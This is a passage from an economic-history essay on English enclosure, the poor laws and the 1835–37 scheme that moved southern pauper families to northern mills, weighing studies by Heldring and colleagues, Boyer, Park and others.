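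J. M. Neeson, who studied Northamptonshire in *Commoners* (1993), accepted that not every villager had common rights. But she also traced landholders through the land-tax returns and found that those with the least land were the most likely to disappear from the records after enclosure. According to an earlier version of the paper by Heldring and colleagues, she found that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in parishes enclosed by Parliament and did not change in those that kept their open fields. At West Haddon the number of landowners fell by 18%, while the lord of the manor, Thomas Whitfield, went from holding 262 acres and the right to collect tithes to holding 600 acres, about a quarter of the parish.

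Neeson and Shaw-Taylor can both be right, because a count of labourers leaves out most of the smallholders whom Neeson followed. If smallholders were the main losers, enclosure did create new wage-earners, but they joined a much larger group who already lived on wages. In Croston, Lancashire, two landed families received almost 600 of the 800 acres of common, and the number of farmers with less than five acres fell from 68 to 40. Losing 28 small farmers was serious for the village, but a large mill employed many more people than that.

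Smallholders could lose land even when the commissioners followed the law. Commissioners gave tithe owners about 20% of the land they redistributed in Buckinghamshire, and 17.4% in Warwickshire, in place of their tithes. At the Buckinghamshire rate, a man with 20 acres might get back 16, free of tithe, and have to help pay for fencing the tithe owner's new land. People who had used the common without a legal right usually did worse. Heldring and colleagues note that at Barton the commissioners rejected 12 to 15% of claims on the commons, and that those who had cut furze and turf typically received nothing. Arthur Young found that few allotments to users without a legal right were larger than an acre. An enclosure commissioner told him that this was too little to keep a cow, and so "both cow and land are sold to the opulent farmer".

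Whether these people then had to leave depended on how much work the farms offered. The economic historian Robert Allen, whose estimates Duan reports, puts the number of men in English and Welsh farming at 612,000 in 1750, 643,000 in 1800 and 985,000 in 1850. On these figures, Chambers was right that farms took on more men, but nearly all of the increase came after 1800. Between 1750 and 1800, male farm employment grew by 5% while the population grew by about 40%, which would have left many young men looking for other work just as the first mills opened. Shaw-Taylor's occupational figures show an almost level share of men in agriculture, which implies that male farm employment grew much faster before 1800 than Allen estimates. The two series cannot both be right, and the difference matters because Chambers's explanation holds only if the new farm jobs appeared when enclosure did.

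Women's daily pay for farm work fell from 60% of men's in the 1740s to 46% a century later. The gap widened between 1760 and 1775 and again between 1785 and 1815, roughly the two busiest periods of enclosure. Duan suggests this was partly because corn replaced dairying in the arable south, so farmers needed fewer dairymaids, and partly because farmers in the south-east increasingly hired men for the harvest and left women to weed, make hay, pick stones and hoe turnips. But when Duan compares counties by how much land they enclosed, enclosure explains only a small part of the fall in women's relative pay. The loss of hand spinning may well explain some of the rest.

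Women's farm earnings suffered most in the arable south-east, far from Lancashire, so the daughters of enclosed villages there were not easy recruits for the early mills, even though mill owners wanted women and children.

### Counties and the south Midlands

Crafts disputed Chambers's evidence and also tested whether enclosure and migration went together. According to Heldring and colleagues, he found "a small but perceptible positive association" between enclosure and out-migration at the county level. He inferred this from the 1841 census, in which villages that Parliament had enclosed had a smaller share of inhabitants born outside the county.

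Crafts's measure is an indirect way to study people leaving, because it counts people who arrived. A village with little work will probably attract few newcomers and lose many of its own young people, so low arrivals may well go with high departures, but they need not. The 1841 census also asked only whether people had been born in the county where they lived, so it missed moves within a county, and Redford thought that most moves were short. Crafts's result counts modestly against the view that enclosure kept people at home, but it does not show that anybody went to a mill.

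Allen looked more directly at the factories in *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992). Most of his evidence comes from the south Midlands, where much open-field land remained for Parliament to enclose. If enclosure had been the mills' main source of workers, one would expect many to have come from this region. Allen concluded that the region did not supply workers to the new industries, which were mostly in the north, and that "southern labor did not flow there". On this evidence, few of the manufacturing towns the Raunds petitioners had in mind can have been in Lancashire.

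Heldring and colleagues accept this conclusion for the south Midlands but think it misses what happened further north. In the 1851 census, the counties that had sent the most people to the industrial north, relative to their 1801 population, were the nearby East and North Ridings of Yorkshire, Nottinghamshire, Lincolnshire and Derbyshire. Migrants from southern counties had gone to London instead. Parliament had enclosed 48% of parishes in the north and 46% in the Midlands, compared with 31% in the east and 24% in the south-west. Parishes enclosed by Parliament were therefore more likely than others to be within reach of a mill town, whether or not enclosure made anyone leave.

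### Parliament's verdicts as an experiment

Comparing enclosed parishes with the rest is risky because landowners chose whether to apply for an enclosure act. Many parishes that never applied, such as Elmstone Hardwicke, were already partly enclosed and had less to gain from an act, so the comparison will miss some of enclosure's effects.

Heldring and colleagues therefore needed an instrumental variable, something that made enclosure more likely in some parishes than in others but did not otherwise affect farms or jobs. They rely on differences between the committees of MPs that checked enclosure bills, although random selection of parishes would have been ideal.

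These MPs usually came from the petitioning county and its neighbours, and they had wide discretion over how strictly to apply the standing orders. About a fifth of bills failed nationally, but in Oxfordshire and Nottinghamshire about a third did. Two identical parishes could have had different chances of enclosure because different MPs judged their bills. Parliament's records rarely list a whole committee, and a parish that never petitioned had no committee at all, so the researchers had to estimate each parish's chances. For each parish, they calculated the share of enclosure petitions from the 350 nearest other parishes that had succeeded.

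For Meldreth in Cambridgeshire, the 350 parishes stretch into Hertfordshire and Bedfordshire. This fits the handling of Meldreth's petition of December 1812: both of Cambridgeshire's MPs were on the committee, and a Hertfordshire MP reported that the bill complied with the standing orders.

Heldring and colleagues first estimate how much the success rate of nearby petitions affected a parish's own chance of enclosure. In the sample with wheat yields, a rise in that rate from zero to one goes with a rise of 0.58 in the probability of enclosure. They then find that the same rise goes with an increase of 0.26 in the logarithm of yields. If nearby success affected yields only by making enclosure more likely, the effect of enclosure is 0.26 divided by 0.58, or 0.45. They call this a 45% increase, although a rise of 0.45 in logarithms is strictly about 57%. The margin of error is wide, from an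 increase of about 8% to more than a doubling.

The same method gives an increase of 0.22 in the Gini coefficient for land, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The average parish had a Gini of 0.74, so this increase would take it to 0.96. The measure covers people who owned or rented land, and counts tenants who owned none as having zero. It leaves out labourers who neither owned nor rented, so the increase supports Neeson's account of vanishing smallholders but does not show how many labourers used the commons.

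These estimates are causal only if the success of nearby petitions had no connection with yields or landownership except through enclosure. Heldring and colleagues found no significant relationship between that success and a parish's wealth and population in 1525, its suitability for wheat, the number of MPs and nobles living there in 1700, or the share of yeomen, the better-off farmers, among people who left wills around that time. But bills also failed because local people opposed them, and committees had to hear their objections. Opposition was probably stronger where many small owners survived, so a district's success rate may partly reflect who owned the land. This is a particular problem for estimating enclosure's effect on land inequality.

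The researchers also left the nearest parishes out of the success rate, in case neighbouring parishes shared good soil or a good market. The yield estimate stays about the same until they drop roughly 100 of the 350, and then it falls to zero. They take this initial stability as evidence against a purely local explanation. The later fall might not count against the result, since more distant parishes were more likely to have different MPs. However, the average county had 387 parishes, so many of those beyond the nearest 100 must still have had the same MPs. If strict or lenient MPs explained the result, one would expect some of the effect to survive.

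The wheat data are also incomplete. They come from surveys made after 1836 to replace tithes with money payments, and these often skipped parishes that had already dealt with their tithes at enclosure, especially in the Midlands. Dropping the Midlands makes little difference to the result, but it also removes much of the area where enclosure was most controversial.

Most earlier estimates of the effect on yields were lower than the 45% that Heldring and colleagues find with their instrument. Allen found a difference of 1.9% for wheat, Michael Turner put the gain at about a quarter, and Young claimed 50%. Without the instrument, Heldring and colleagues find a difference of only 3% between enclosed and other parishes. They attribute the gap to the instrument, which measures the effect in parishes whose landowners might or might not have enclosed, and these had more to gain than places already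 half enclosed. For the average parish they estimate a gain of around 11%, about three quarters lower than 45%.

Rents on charity land provide further evidence, which does not depend on the MPs. Charities owned land all over England, and official inquiries recorded the rents of individual plots at different dates. In the decade of enclosure, rents on enclosed plots rose by about a quarter of their average level relative to plots that remained open, and the two groups had not been diverging beforehand. On the usual assumptions, this implies a productivity gain of about 7.5%. It seems safe to say that enclosure made land more productive, but reasonable to doubt that it raised the typical parish's wheat yield by anything like 45%.

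Better yields could have come with more farm work or less. Enclosed parishes grew more turnips and were more likely to use the four-course rotation of wheat, barley, clover and turnips, both of which Chambers expected to create work. They had more grassland, probably because owners kept former commons as pasture, but no less ploughland. This is closer to Chambers's account than to Marx's examples of ploughland turned almost entirely into pasture. It provides little evidence about winter work, or about whether the jobs went to the people who had lost the common.

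### Jobs in the village and journeys north

Heldring and colleagues study industry and migration mainly by comparing enclosed parishes directly with others, allowing for area, altitude, soil, region, latitude and longitude, so these results are correlations. Their instrumental-variable estimates for the same outcomes, given in an appendix, differ enormously from these results.

| Outcome | Average across parishes | Enclosed parishes compared with others | Instrument estimate |
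|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat yield, 1836 | About 21 bushels an acre | 3% higher | 45% higher |
| Land Gini, 1836 | 0.74 | 0.03 to 0.04 higher | 0.22 higher |
| Men over 20 working in manufacturing, 1831 | 3.0% | 1.0 to 1.4 points higher | 17 to 20 points higher |
| Parish has a textile mill, 1838 | 2.6% | 0.7 to 0.8 points likelier | 7 to 17 points likelier |
| Parish is a top sender to the industrial north, 1851 | 5% | 3 points likelier | 59 points likelier |
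| Parish is a top sender of migrants who work in manufacturing, 1851 | 12% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

An enclosure act is unlikely to have raised manufacturing employment in a typical village from 3% to over 20%, or the village's chance of being a top sender from 5% to 64%. The instrument picks out parishes that were unusually responsive, which could partly explain such large estimates. A simpler explanation is that petitions succeeded more often in districts that were industrialising or close to the mills for reasons other than enclosure. If so, the estimates for yields and land inequality may also be too high, because they use the same instrument.

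The direct comparison for manufacturing is more believable but harder to interpret. Enclosure could have released workers for local industry, or the better roads that often came with it could have attracted a mill. A growing industrial district also needs more food, which gives nearby landowners a reason to enclose. The sample leaves out about 600 cities and towns, so the men in these figures worked in manufacturing in the villages where they lived. The result is about rural industry and does not show that villagers moved to factory towns such as Manchester.

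To measure migration, the researchers used the complete 1851 census, which recorded where each person lived and was born. They counted the people from each parish who had moved to Lancashire, Cheshire or the West Riding, excluding parishes in those counties. About 41% of parishes had sent nobody there. Enclosed parishes were 12 percentage points less likely to have sent nobody. The researchers then ranked the remaining parishes by the share of their migrants who had gone to the industrial north and classed the top fifth as top senders. Because of ties and the parishes that sent nobody, top senders made up only 5% of the whole sample. Enclosed parishes were 3 percentage points more likely to be top senders. The difference was also 3 points when the ranking compared migrants to the industrial north with migrants to London.

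Marx went on to argue that the dispossessed became factory workers. Heldring and colleagues looked at the occupations of people who had left their parishes and found no reliable sign that those from enclosed parishes were more likely to work in manufacturing, even among those who had gone north. However, their definition of manufacturing combines three classes from a standard list of occupations, and these include general labourers and many craftsmen, such as tailors, shoemakers and bricklayers, as well as mill hands. This broad definition could have hidden a difference in factory work alone.

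Heldring and colleagues say their results "partially support Marx's argument", because enclosure was associated with migration to the industrial north but not with manufacturing work after arrival. They think the link with migration is mostly because Parliament enclosed more parishes near the mills, and people tended to move short distances. That explanation is plausible, but it removes much of the support for Marx. If villagers from an unenclosed parish ten miles from Manchester were as likely to move there as those from an enclosed parish equally close, they moved because it was near, not because they had lost common land.

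The comparisons allow for location, which should remove at least part of this effect. But they use broad regions and map coordinates, which are only a crude measure of distance from the mills. The study puts parishes in northern Nottinghamshire and southern Lincolnshire in the same region, although their people faced very different journeys. A better test would compare enclosed and open parishes at the same distance from Manchester or Leeds.

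The measure of top senders also leaves out how many people left. Suppose ten people leave one parish and eight go north, while a hundred leave another and forty go north. The first parish ranks higher, with 80% of its migrants in the north against 40%, even though the second sent five times as many people north. The result is therefore better evidence of where migrants went than of whether enclosure made more people leave. A January 2021 draft by Heldring and colleagues reported lower population density in enclosed parishes, which would have been more direct evidence that people had left, but the 2024 version does not include that result. As of August 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the study as a working paper in 2022, listed no journal version.

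The 1851 census also counted only people who were still alive, and most of the village-born people it recorded in Lancashire would have moved there in the previous thirty or forty years. Someone who left home at twenty after an enclosure in 1775 would have been ninety-six. The census is therefore much better evidence about who joined the mill towns after 1815 than about who worked in the first mills, when owners had no established factory workforce to hire from.

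## How the poor laws held rural workers back and moved them north

Labourers in the southern grain counties had the most to gain from moving to the mill districts, but few went. Robert Hyde Greg, whose family owned cotton mills in Cheshire and Lancashire, blamed the poor laws for tying them to their parishes. In September 1834 he wrote to Edwin Chadwick, secretary to the new Poor Law Commission, that "nothing but the poor laws has prevented this circulation" (letter reproduced by The Victorian Web). Four months later the Commission's officials were helping to bring southern families to his mill.

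### Winter relief and the harvest

A married labourer who lost his job in a Suffolk village in November could expect relief from his own parish until spring. According to Boyer, a typical parish in the rural south and east also paid a small weekly sum to labourers with four or more children under ten or twelve. If the same man lost a job in Bolton, he would have to apply for relief where he had no settlement, and the officers there could send his whole family back. Leaving home therefore meant giving up a kind of insurance, which was worth most to men with large families and less to young single men, who had no child allowance to lose.

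But removal was expensive, which limited how often parishes used it. James Stephen Taylor (1991), in *A Different Kind of Speenhamland*, cites an estimate that it often cost a parish more than £8, and that legal expenses could exceed £20. An overseer who expected a newcomer to be back at work within a month had good reason to let him stay.

Large farmers wanted labourers to stay in the village, because a grain farm needed many hands at harvest and far fewer in winter. According to Econlib's *Politics and Welfare*, a farmer could hire a man by the year, or pay him enough in the busy season to support his family through the rest of the year. Either way, the farmer alone bore the cost of keeping him from leaving for another farm or a town. The poor law gave farmers a cheaper option, because they could lay the man off in winter and let the parish support him.

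Suppose, with invented figures, that a labourer will stay in the village for 10s. a week, or 520s. a year, and that a farmer needs him for only 30 weeks. Hiring him all year costs the farmer 520s. If the farmer instead pays him for 30 weeks and the parish supports him at the same rate for the other 22, wages come to 300s. and relief to 220s. If farmers who hire labour pay half the poor rate, they pay 110s. of that relief, and their total cost falls to 410s. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and farmers who rely on family labour pay the other 110s., although they do not employ him.

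Farmers could arrange this because they dominated the parish meeting, where from 1818 a large property holder had up to six votes. Boyer (1986), in *The Old Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market in Southern England*, compared parishes and found that relief spending varied with the crops grown, the political power of farmers who hired labour, distance from London and the work available in cottage trades. This roughly fits the view that farmers used relief to hold on to seasonal workers. In pasture districts, where farm work was steadier, fewer able-bodied men needed casual relief. The historian Steven King, whom Boyer cites, instead explains regional differences in relief by the attitudes of officials and the poor themselves.

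Farmers therefore could not always do without the men who were on relief in January. In February 1831 a witness told a House of Lords committee that the midland counties had "by no means Population enough" to get in the harvest without Irish and Welsh labourers, according to the evidence on British History Online.

It is harder to say how many people stayed at home because of the poor laws. Boyer (1986), in *The Poor Law, Migration, and Economic Growth*, estimated how much the economy lost because relief prevented migration, and concluded that the effect on national product was at worst small and negative. Greg's "nothing but the poor laws" was certainly an exaggeration. Park (2008), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, points to other obstacles to moving north, including the length and cost of the journey and differences in dress, dialect and diet. Most people who left East Anglia and the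 south-east went to London, which was much nearer than the north.

### Relief sent to the mill towns

Parishes could also help people to leave by paying them relief after they had gone. Taylor calls this an "Industrial Speenhamland", because the home parish topped up low wages or supported a family through sickness and unemployment while a factory owner elsewhere benefited from the family's work. Kirkby Lonsdale, a small town in Westmorland, did this on a large scale. An archivist who studied its accounts identified 281 paupers, 47% of whom drew relief while living more than ten miles away.

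The home parish and the mill town could both gain from this arrangement. Sending a few shillings to Manchester during a slump might cost the parish less than fetching a family back and supporting all of its members. The town kept workers whom its employers would want again. Park quotes Henry Coppock, clerk to the Stockport poor law union, who told a parliamentary committee in 1847 that the town's industry would suffer seriously if skilled workers dispersed in every depression. He preferred to keep them on short-term relief until trade improved, and their home parishes paid much of the cost. Between 1839 and 1846, about a fifth of relief in the manufacturing towns of the West Riding went to people with a settlement elsewhere.

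Mill owners relied on other people's rates to keep a reserve of labour alive over several years, as southern farmers did over the seasons. They wanted the workers back eventually, but not enough to pay them in the meantime.

How much this helped southerners is uncertain. Taylor suspects that northern counties used it most, though Snell also found it in midland industrial villages, in and around London, and elsewhere in the south. In 1798 the parish meeting at Cheriton Bishop in Devon agreed that an overseer who paid anyone living outside the parish without its consent would bear the loss himself.

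### Polanyi and the date of 1834

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that the poor laws did more than slow migration: they kept England from having a competitive national labour market until 1834. Parliament eased the settlement laws in 1795, which might have created such a market, but in the same year the Speenhamland magistrates guaranteed labourers a living whatever they earned. Labourers then had less reason to look for better-paid work, and employers could cut wages knowing that the parish would make up the difference. In his view, people came to depend fully on selling their labour only when the New Poor Law ended relief at home for the able-bodied.

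The growing movement out of the countryside in the second quarter of the century fits Polanyi's date fairly well. But allowance scales were mostly a temporary measure in the south, and Lancashire was attracting large numbers of people long before 1834. James Phillips Kay, an assistant poor law commissioner, estimated migration into Lancashire by subtracting the surplus of christenings over burials from the county's population growth. Park reports his estimates of more than 45,000 migrants between 1801 and 1810, more than 88,000 in the next decade and almost 170,000 in the 1820s. These figures are probably too high, because many babies never had an Anglican christening. Kay thought that most of the migrants came from neighbouring counties, and he also counted large numbers of Irish. Lancashire's labour market therefore already extended to Ireland, though few people came from Suffolk.

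The New Poor Law of 1834 made life harder for poor people in the south, which may have pushed more of them to leave, but it did not create a national labour market. If it had, one would expect regional pay to converge soon afterwards, but in the 1830s and 1840s farm labourers still earned less than 8s. a week in Dorset and more than 12s. in Lancashire. The Act also kept the settlement system and made a new settlement harder to acquire, since a labourer could no longer earn one through a year's service. Parliament did not protect people who had lived in a place for five years from removal until 1846.

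### The mill owners' letters

Edmund Ashworth and his brother Henry owned two cotton mills near Bolton. On 9 June 1834, while officials were still working on the poor law bill, Edmund asked Chadwick for "every facility" to be given to moving labourers between counties. Park quotes him as saying that this would tend to equalise wages and would prevent some of the recent "turn-outs", or strikes. Henry wrote on the same day that manufacturing was "very inadequately supplied with labourers". He blamed the poor laws and the trade unions, and wanted the unions overturned.

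In his letter of 17 September, Greg wrote that machinery in one of his mills had stood idle for twelve months for lack of workers, and that he could not start his new machinery in another. Even his parlours had no doors, because a meeting of the joiners had stopped work on them. He proposed that overcrowded parishes send lists of families to offices in two or three large towns, where manufacturers could choose the ones they needed. He hoped that southerners would replace some of the Irish, but he did not want "insubordinate sturdy paupers". He expected trade to grow in 1835 and warned that further demand for labour would "still further increase the unions, drunkenness and high wages".

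Other evidence also points to a shortage of mill workers. In 1835 Kay estimated that new mills in Lancashire would need about 45,000 more hands. In a letter from February that year, quoted by Tameside Family History, Henry Ashworth wrote that workers were scarcer in his neighbourhood than he had ever known. Stalybridge had grown from about 1,000 people to 15,000 in forty years, and factories under construction in that area alone would need 5,000 more workers. The Factory Act of 1833 had cut the hours of younger children, which made teenagers more valuable to spinners who needed assistants. These estimates came from men who wanted the scheme to go ahead, but new factories were in fact being built.

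### From Bledlow to the mills

The first families came from Bledlow in Buckinghamshire. In December 1834, 32 paupers there told the Poor Law Commissioners in a letter that several of them had gone without food since the previous evening. *The Times* printed the letter, and an assistant commissioner, William Gilbert, visited them with offers of work from Greg and the Ashworths. According to *Pauper Migration under the New Poor law*, a family with four working members could earn 24s. a week at first and 30s. after a year. The Bledlow families had said they were living on 7s. Most still refused, and one labourer's wife told Gilbert she would rather stay on 7s. than go to Lancashire for 30s.

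John Howlett, who had earned 10s. a week in Bledlow, accepted and worked twelve hours a day as a cowman and labourer at Greg's mill village of Styal. Three daughters aged 12 to 16 worked eleven and a half hours a day in the mill, and his ten-year-old son Timothy worked eight. The family earned 24s. a week in the first year and 27s. in the second, mostly because the children now had regular paid work.

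At first the Commissioners left parishes and employers to deal with each other. Some parish officers took the chance to get rid of people they thought idle, and the manufacturers complained. In the autumn of 1835 the Commissioners therefore appointed Richard Muggeridge in Manchester and Robert Baker in Leeds as migration agents, and a third agent, Charles Marshall, to put families on canal boats in London. Parish officers recorded each person's name, age and occupation on a printed form and added a character reference. Muggeridge or Baker then looked for an employer. Before the family left, he drew up a contract, which normally ran for three years at wages that rose each year.

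Employers wanted children's labour. George Thompson, a cotton spinner near Leeds, sent out handbills for "a widow woman" with two, three or four children. In practice, seven in eight of the families were headed by a man, and most employers found him some work, typically at 11s. to 14s. a week. An average family had about nine members, and girls outnumbered boys by 126 to 100. William Mills of Lavenham in Suffolk went to a mill at Hyde in March 1836 for 13s. a week, and three of his children earned 12s. between them. Under the contract, the family's weekly pay rose from 25s. in the first year to 34s. 6d. in the second. In Kay's 1838 survey of farmers in Norfolk and Suffolk, the average income of a labouring family there was 14s. 8d., assuming full employment.

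### How many went, and how many stayed

In 1843 the Commissioners produced a return of the migrants for Parliament. Park built a database from it and added names from letters, parish records and the census.

| Source | Period | Families | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muggeridge's first count | To July 1836 | 329 | 2,673 |
| Muggeridge's later estimate | To mid-1837 | – | About 5,000 |
| Parliamentary return of 1843 | Mostly late 1835 to spring 1837 | 519 | 4,722, including 239 who went singly or as young married men |
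| Park's database | January 1835 to June 1837 | 534 | Over 5,000 |

The return misses many of the families who left before the agents took over. It lists 47 people from Bledlow and 56 from Princes Risborough, whereas Gilbert had counted 83 and 102 by June 1835. Park found about 500 people not in the return. At the average family size, they would make up nearly 60 families, but he counts only 15 more families than the return does. Some of the extra people may belong to families that the return lists incompletely, but it seems safer to treat 534 families as a minimum. The total of about 5,000 people is more reliable, because Muggeridge's estimate and Park's names roughly agree.

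*Pauper Migration under the New Poor law* states that the poor rates paid for about 10,000 people to move by July 1837. That figure probably includes both the people who moved under the scheme and those who followed them independently. Muggeridge estimated that one person had followed independently for each one he had placed, but he had an interest in the scheme's success, and nobody counted the followers. Still, letters home urged relatives to come, and in the 1851 census Park often found other people from the same southern villages living near the original migrants.

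Park searched the 1841 and 1851 censuses for a random sample of 154 migrant families and found that 70.7% had remained in the manufacturing districts. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be six or seven percentage points higher or lower. The Commissioners had claimed that probably no more than 5% of the migrants returned, but they were writing within about two years of most departures. A definite job made an early return less likely. Of the 1,660 people who had left Suffolk with a contract by July 1837, 53 had gone back, compared with 59 of the 345 who had left without one.

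Park concludes that those who stayed in the north thought themselves better off. They could usually have gone home at no cost, since employers or poor law officers would have arranged the journey. Greg tried to send one sickly family back to Bledlow and even dismissed them, but they stayed near the mill for a year until he took them on again. Two thirds of the sample moved on from the first township they went to, so many families were finding new employers for themselves. But the alternative was a village where the parish might now offer only the workhouse, so their staying shows that they preferred the north to that, not that they were content.

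Ratepayers in the south gained less than they had hoped. Suffolk parishes spent £3,746 on travel and clothing for families whose relief had cost £1,954 in the previous year, so they needed nearly two years of savings to recover the money. Park compared 62 rural parishes that sent families with 225 that did not, in the same nine poor law unions. Poor rates fell steeply in both groups between 1832–35 and 1835–38, with no statistically significant difference between them. Parishes that lost a larger share of their people did not see a larger fall either. In eight of the nine unions, rates fell somewhat further in the parishes that sent families, so the scheme may have saved them a little. But rates roughly halved almost everywhere, so the New Poor Law better explains most of the fall.

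### Whether parishes forced families to go

The Commissioners always described migration as voluntary, but many local officials saw that the threat of the workhouse could persuade people to leave. In January 1835 Bledlow's assistant overseer wrote that no distant job would induce labourers to move "till the workhouse system be adopted". Gilbert assured one man, Daniel Butler, that he would not force him to move, but in the same conversation warned him that the parish would soon stop his relief and he would have to enter the workhouse.

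Later that year Edmund Oldfield of Ashill in Norfolk asked the Commissioners for power to refuse relief to paupers who turned down a job elsewhere. They replied that they could not let parishes compel anyone to migrate, but that a person who could live comfortably by moving had a less urgent claim to relief. When the clerk of the local union asked the same question a few weeks later, the Commissioners told him to "offer them the house", meaning the workhouse.

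Susan Ling, a widow from Blaxhall in Suffolk, told a Lords committee that officials had continually urged her to go to Lancashire. The vice-chairman of her poor law union denied that the union stopped allowances because people refused to migrate. Under further questioning, he admitted that the board had taken her refusals into account when it cut her relief and ordered her into the workhouse. Sophia Booth, a widow from Woodbridge, refused both the workhouse and Lancashire. She lived for three months on gleaning, washing and selling wild fruit, then agreed to go. Her union blamed the loss of her relief on a false statement of the family's earnings and on her daughters' conduct.

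Opponents of the New Poor Law had sought out many of these witnesses, and widows made better publicity than able-bodied men, so the hearings are a poor guide to how common the pressure was. Both parliamentary committees still found a problem. The Lords called it a misapprehension caused by officials who recommended migration too urgently, while the Commons committee insisted that relief should not depend on agreeing to migrate. Some people clearly needed no pressure. After a Suffolk labourer sent to inspect the north reported back enthusiastically, the chairman of the Woodbridge board complained that would-be migrants were besieging his house.

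Park accepts that some officials withdrew relief to make people leave, but thinks the 70% who stayed, and the friends who joined them, suggest that most were not forced. This is a reasonable inference about the friends. But a widow who left because the parish had stopped her allowance would still have gone under pressure, even if she later came to like Lancashire.

### More workers, or cheaper ones

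On 27 March 1835 John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and MP who opposed the New Poor Law, asked the House of Commons for the letters in which manufacturers had claimed to be short of workers. Charles Hindley, another MP, supported him by citing a committee's finding that 24,000 people in Bolton depended entirely on handloom weaving, a trade already in decline, and that many were in distress. According to Hansard, he argued that low pay among so many people who could work in the mills was strong evidence of too much labour, and that bringing in southern families would only make things worse. The House rejected Fielden's request by 121 votes to 3. The vote was about publishing the letters, so it does not show whether MPs thought Hindley was wrong about Bolton.

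Hindley had a strong case against the Ashworths, whose mills were only a few miles from Bolton. Henry Ashworth himself wrote in a letter that people from the poorest handloom districts had helped to fill Stalybridge, so weavers' families could clearly become factory workers. But employers mainly wanted teenagers in the villages where their mills stood, so a mill in a remote valley that needed girls of fourteen had little use for an adult weaver in Bolton. Of some 200 families sent to Lancashire, Park can place only one in Manchester, four in Preston and one in Rochdale, compared with 33 in Newchurch-in-Rossendale.

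The evidence on pay supports the critics more clearly. Greg and the Ashworths had both told Chadwick they would pay the southern children less than the usual rate. Park compared the migrants' contracts in cotton mills with the wages of local children in 1833. Up to the age of 16, migrant girls earned about as much as local girls, and migrant boys slightly less than local boys. But by 22, local men earned more than 16s. a week, nearly double the pay of male migrants of the same age. Park thinks this was partly because the migrants worked in low-paid departments, where they had less chance to learn spinning. Inexperience could explain some of the difference, but not why about 80 workers walked out of Ainsworth's mill at Little Bolton in August 1836. They said the owners had brought in Suffolk families at much lower wages and dismissed six or seven existing hands.

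The Ashworths said that they had dismissed nobody and that young workers' wages were higher than ever. This may also have been true, because an employer can be short of workers and still try to hold wages down. Suppose a mill employs 300 people at 10s. a week and wants 30 more, each of whom would add 15s. a week to its takings. If local people will come only for 11s., the mill will probably have to pay everyone 11s. Hiring them would then add 630s. to the weekly wage bill but only 450s. to takings. If the 30 workers come from Suffolk for 10s., they add 300s. to the wage bill, and the mill gains 150s. a week. The owner therefore wants more workers at 10s. but would not hire them at the 11s. that local people want.

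This seems the best reading of the letters from Greg and the Ashworths. Their idle machines and new mills are evidence of real demand for workers, and their complaints about unions and high wages show that they hoped to find those workers without paying more. The scheme was too small to affect general wages much, since 5,000 people were few compared with the number who moved into Lancashire in the 1820s, but it could matter a good deal in one mill or village.

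When Parliament returned to the subject in February 1843, the MP W. B. Ferrand claimed that the Commissioners' agents had "kidnapped" southerners, that employers had halved their promised wages and that hundreds had died of smallpox. According to Hansard, Milner Gibson, a Manchester MP who defended the scheme, denied this and argued that without the southerners the mills would have hired Irish labourers, which would have depressed wages even more. The return that Ferrand obtained gave the wages in the contracts but not the wages paid, and it did not record deaths, so it could not settle the argument. Ministers also told him that the Commission had neither the original nor a copy of Greg's letter, although the Commissioners had printed it in their annual report for 1835.

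### The slump and the labourers nobody hired

The scheme was busiest between spring and midsummer 1836, when it sent as many as 40 families north in a single month. By the following spring trade was so bad that employers were cancelling contracts with families who had not yet left. The last family under the scheme arrived in June 1837. Parish officers had believed that the three-year contracts bound employers to provide work, but many migrants were soon on short time or had no work. The officers of Semley in Wiltshire spent nearly £20 sending the Maidment family to a silk mill in Derby, then heard in May 1837 that the firm had no work for them. William Boorman, a migrant from Kent, wrote home that the masters had advertised for hands when local people struck for higher wages, but no longer wanted the newcomers now that times were bad.

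The demand for these workers was real but lasted about two years. When trade recovered in the mid-1840s, the Commissioners did not revive the scheme. A parliamentary committee, quoted by Banbury Museum, had earlier found a "superabundant population" in the cotton districts and proposed paying for about 1,200 families to emigrate, especially to Nova Scotia.

In the south, the scheme had barely reduced the number of people without winter work. At Pulborough in Sussex, 176 of 308 men had no job during one winter in the early 1830s. The Commissioners authorised loans to parishes that wanted to send people to Canada or Australia, and those who went were mostly young families and single people. The official remedy for able-bodied men who stayed was the workhouse. The Commissioners thought that farmers would have to raise wages once the parish stopped topping them up. According to the Victorian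 Web, that rise did not come until the 1850s, and many labourers and their families had to enter the workhouse in the meantime.

After 1834 each parish still had to pay for its own poor, so landowners had a reason to keep labourers from living on their land even when they needed the labour. A Suffolk landowner told Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* about one parish where this happened (Dickens Journals Online). It belonged to a single owner and needed forty or fifty labourers, but had cottages for only six or seven. The rest had to live in neighbouring parishes, which supported them when there was no work.

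## How mill owners recruited workers and kept them at work

Early mill owners built cottages to attract workers, whereas some landowners kept cottages scarce so that labourers would live in another parish. A spinning mill of the 1780s needed a strong, steady fall of water, and many of the best sites lay in Pennine and Derbyshire valleys with few inhabitants, most of whom already had a farm, a loom or both. The mills also had a bad reputation. According to Sidney Pollard's *Factory Discipline in the Industrial Revolution* (1963), many owners modelled their works on workhouses and prisons, deliberately or by accident, and working people knew this.

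### Families for the country mills

Richard Arkwright, who patented a water-powered spinning machine, began building a mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. That December he advertised in the *Derby Mercury* for craftsmen to make his machines, and offered women and children work at good wages. By 1781 he was asking for weavers with large families and for children over seven. His three-storey cottages had a well-lit workroom on the top floor, where a father could weave or knit stockings while his wife and children worked in the mill. Samuel Oldknow, whose mill was at Mellor, near Stockport, employed fathers on his farms and at his limekilns.

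Suppose, with invented figures, that three children each add 5s. a week to a mill's takings and earn 3s. Their father earns 10s. from a farmer and will not move for less than 11s., but his carting and fencing would be worth only 8s. to the mill owner. The owner would never hire the father alone, but he would gain by hiring the family as long as their cottage cost him less than 3s. a week, because he would make 6s. on the children and lose 3s. on the father. The family's income would rise from 10s. to 20s., mostly because it would have four earners instead of one. The Howletts of Bledlow gained from their move in much the same way.

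Families who came to country mills tended to stay. Pollard puts annual turnover at 16% of the workforce for the Strutts, who had mills in rural Derbyshire, and at about 100% for McConnel and Kennedy, a large Manchester firm with a reputation as a good employer. Low turnover at country mills is poor evidence that people liked the work, because a family that quit could lose its cottage and several jobs at once, often with no other mill within walking distance.

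### How a parish bound a child

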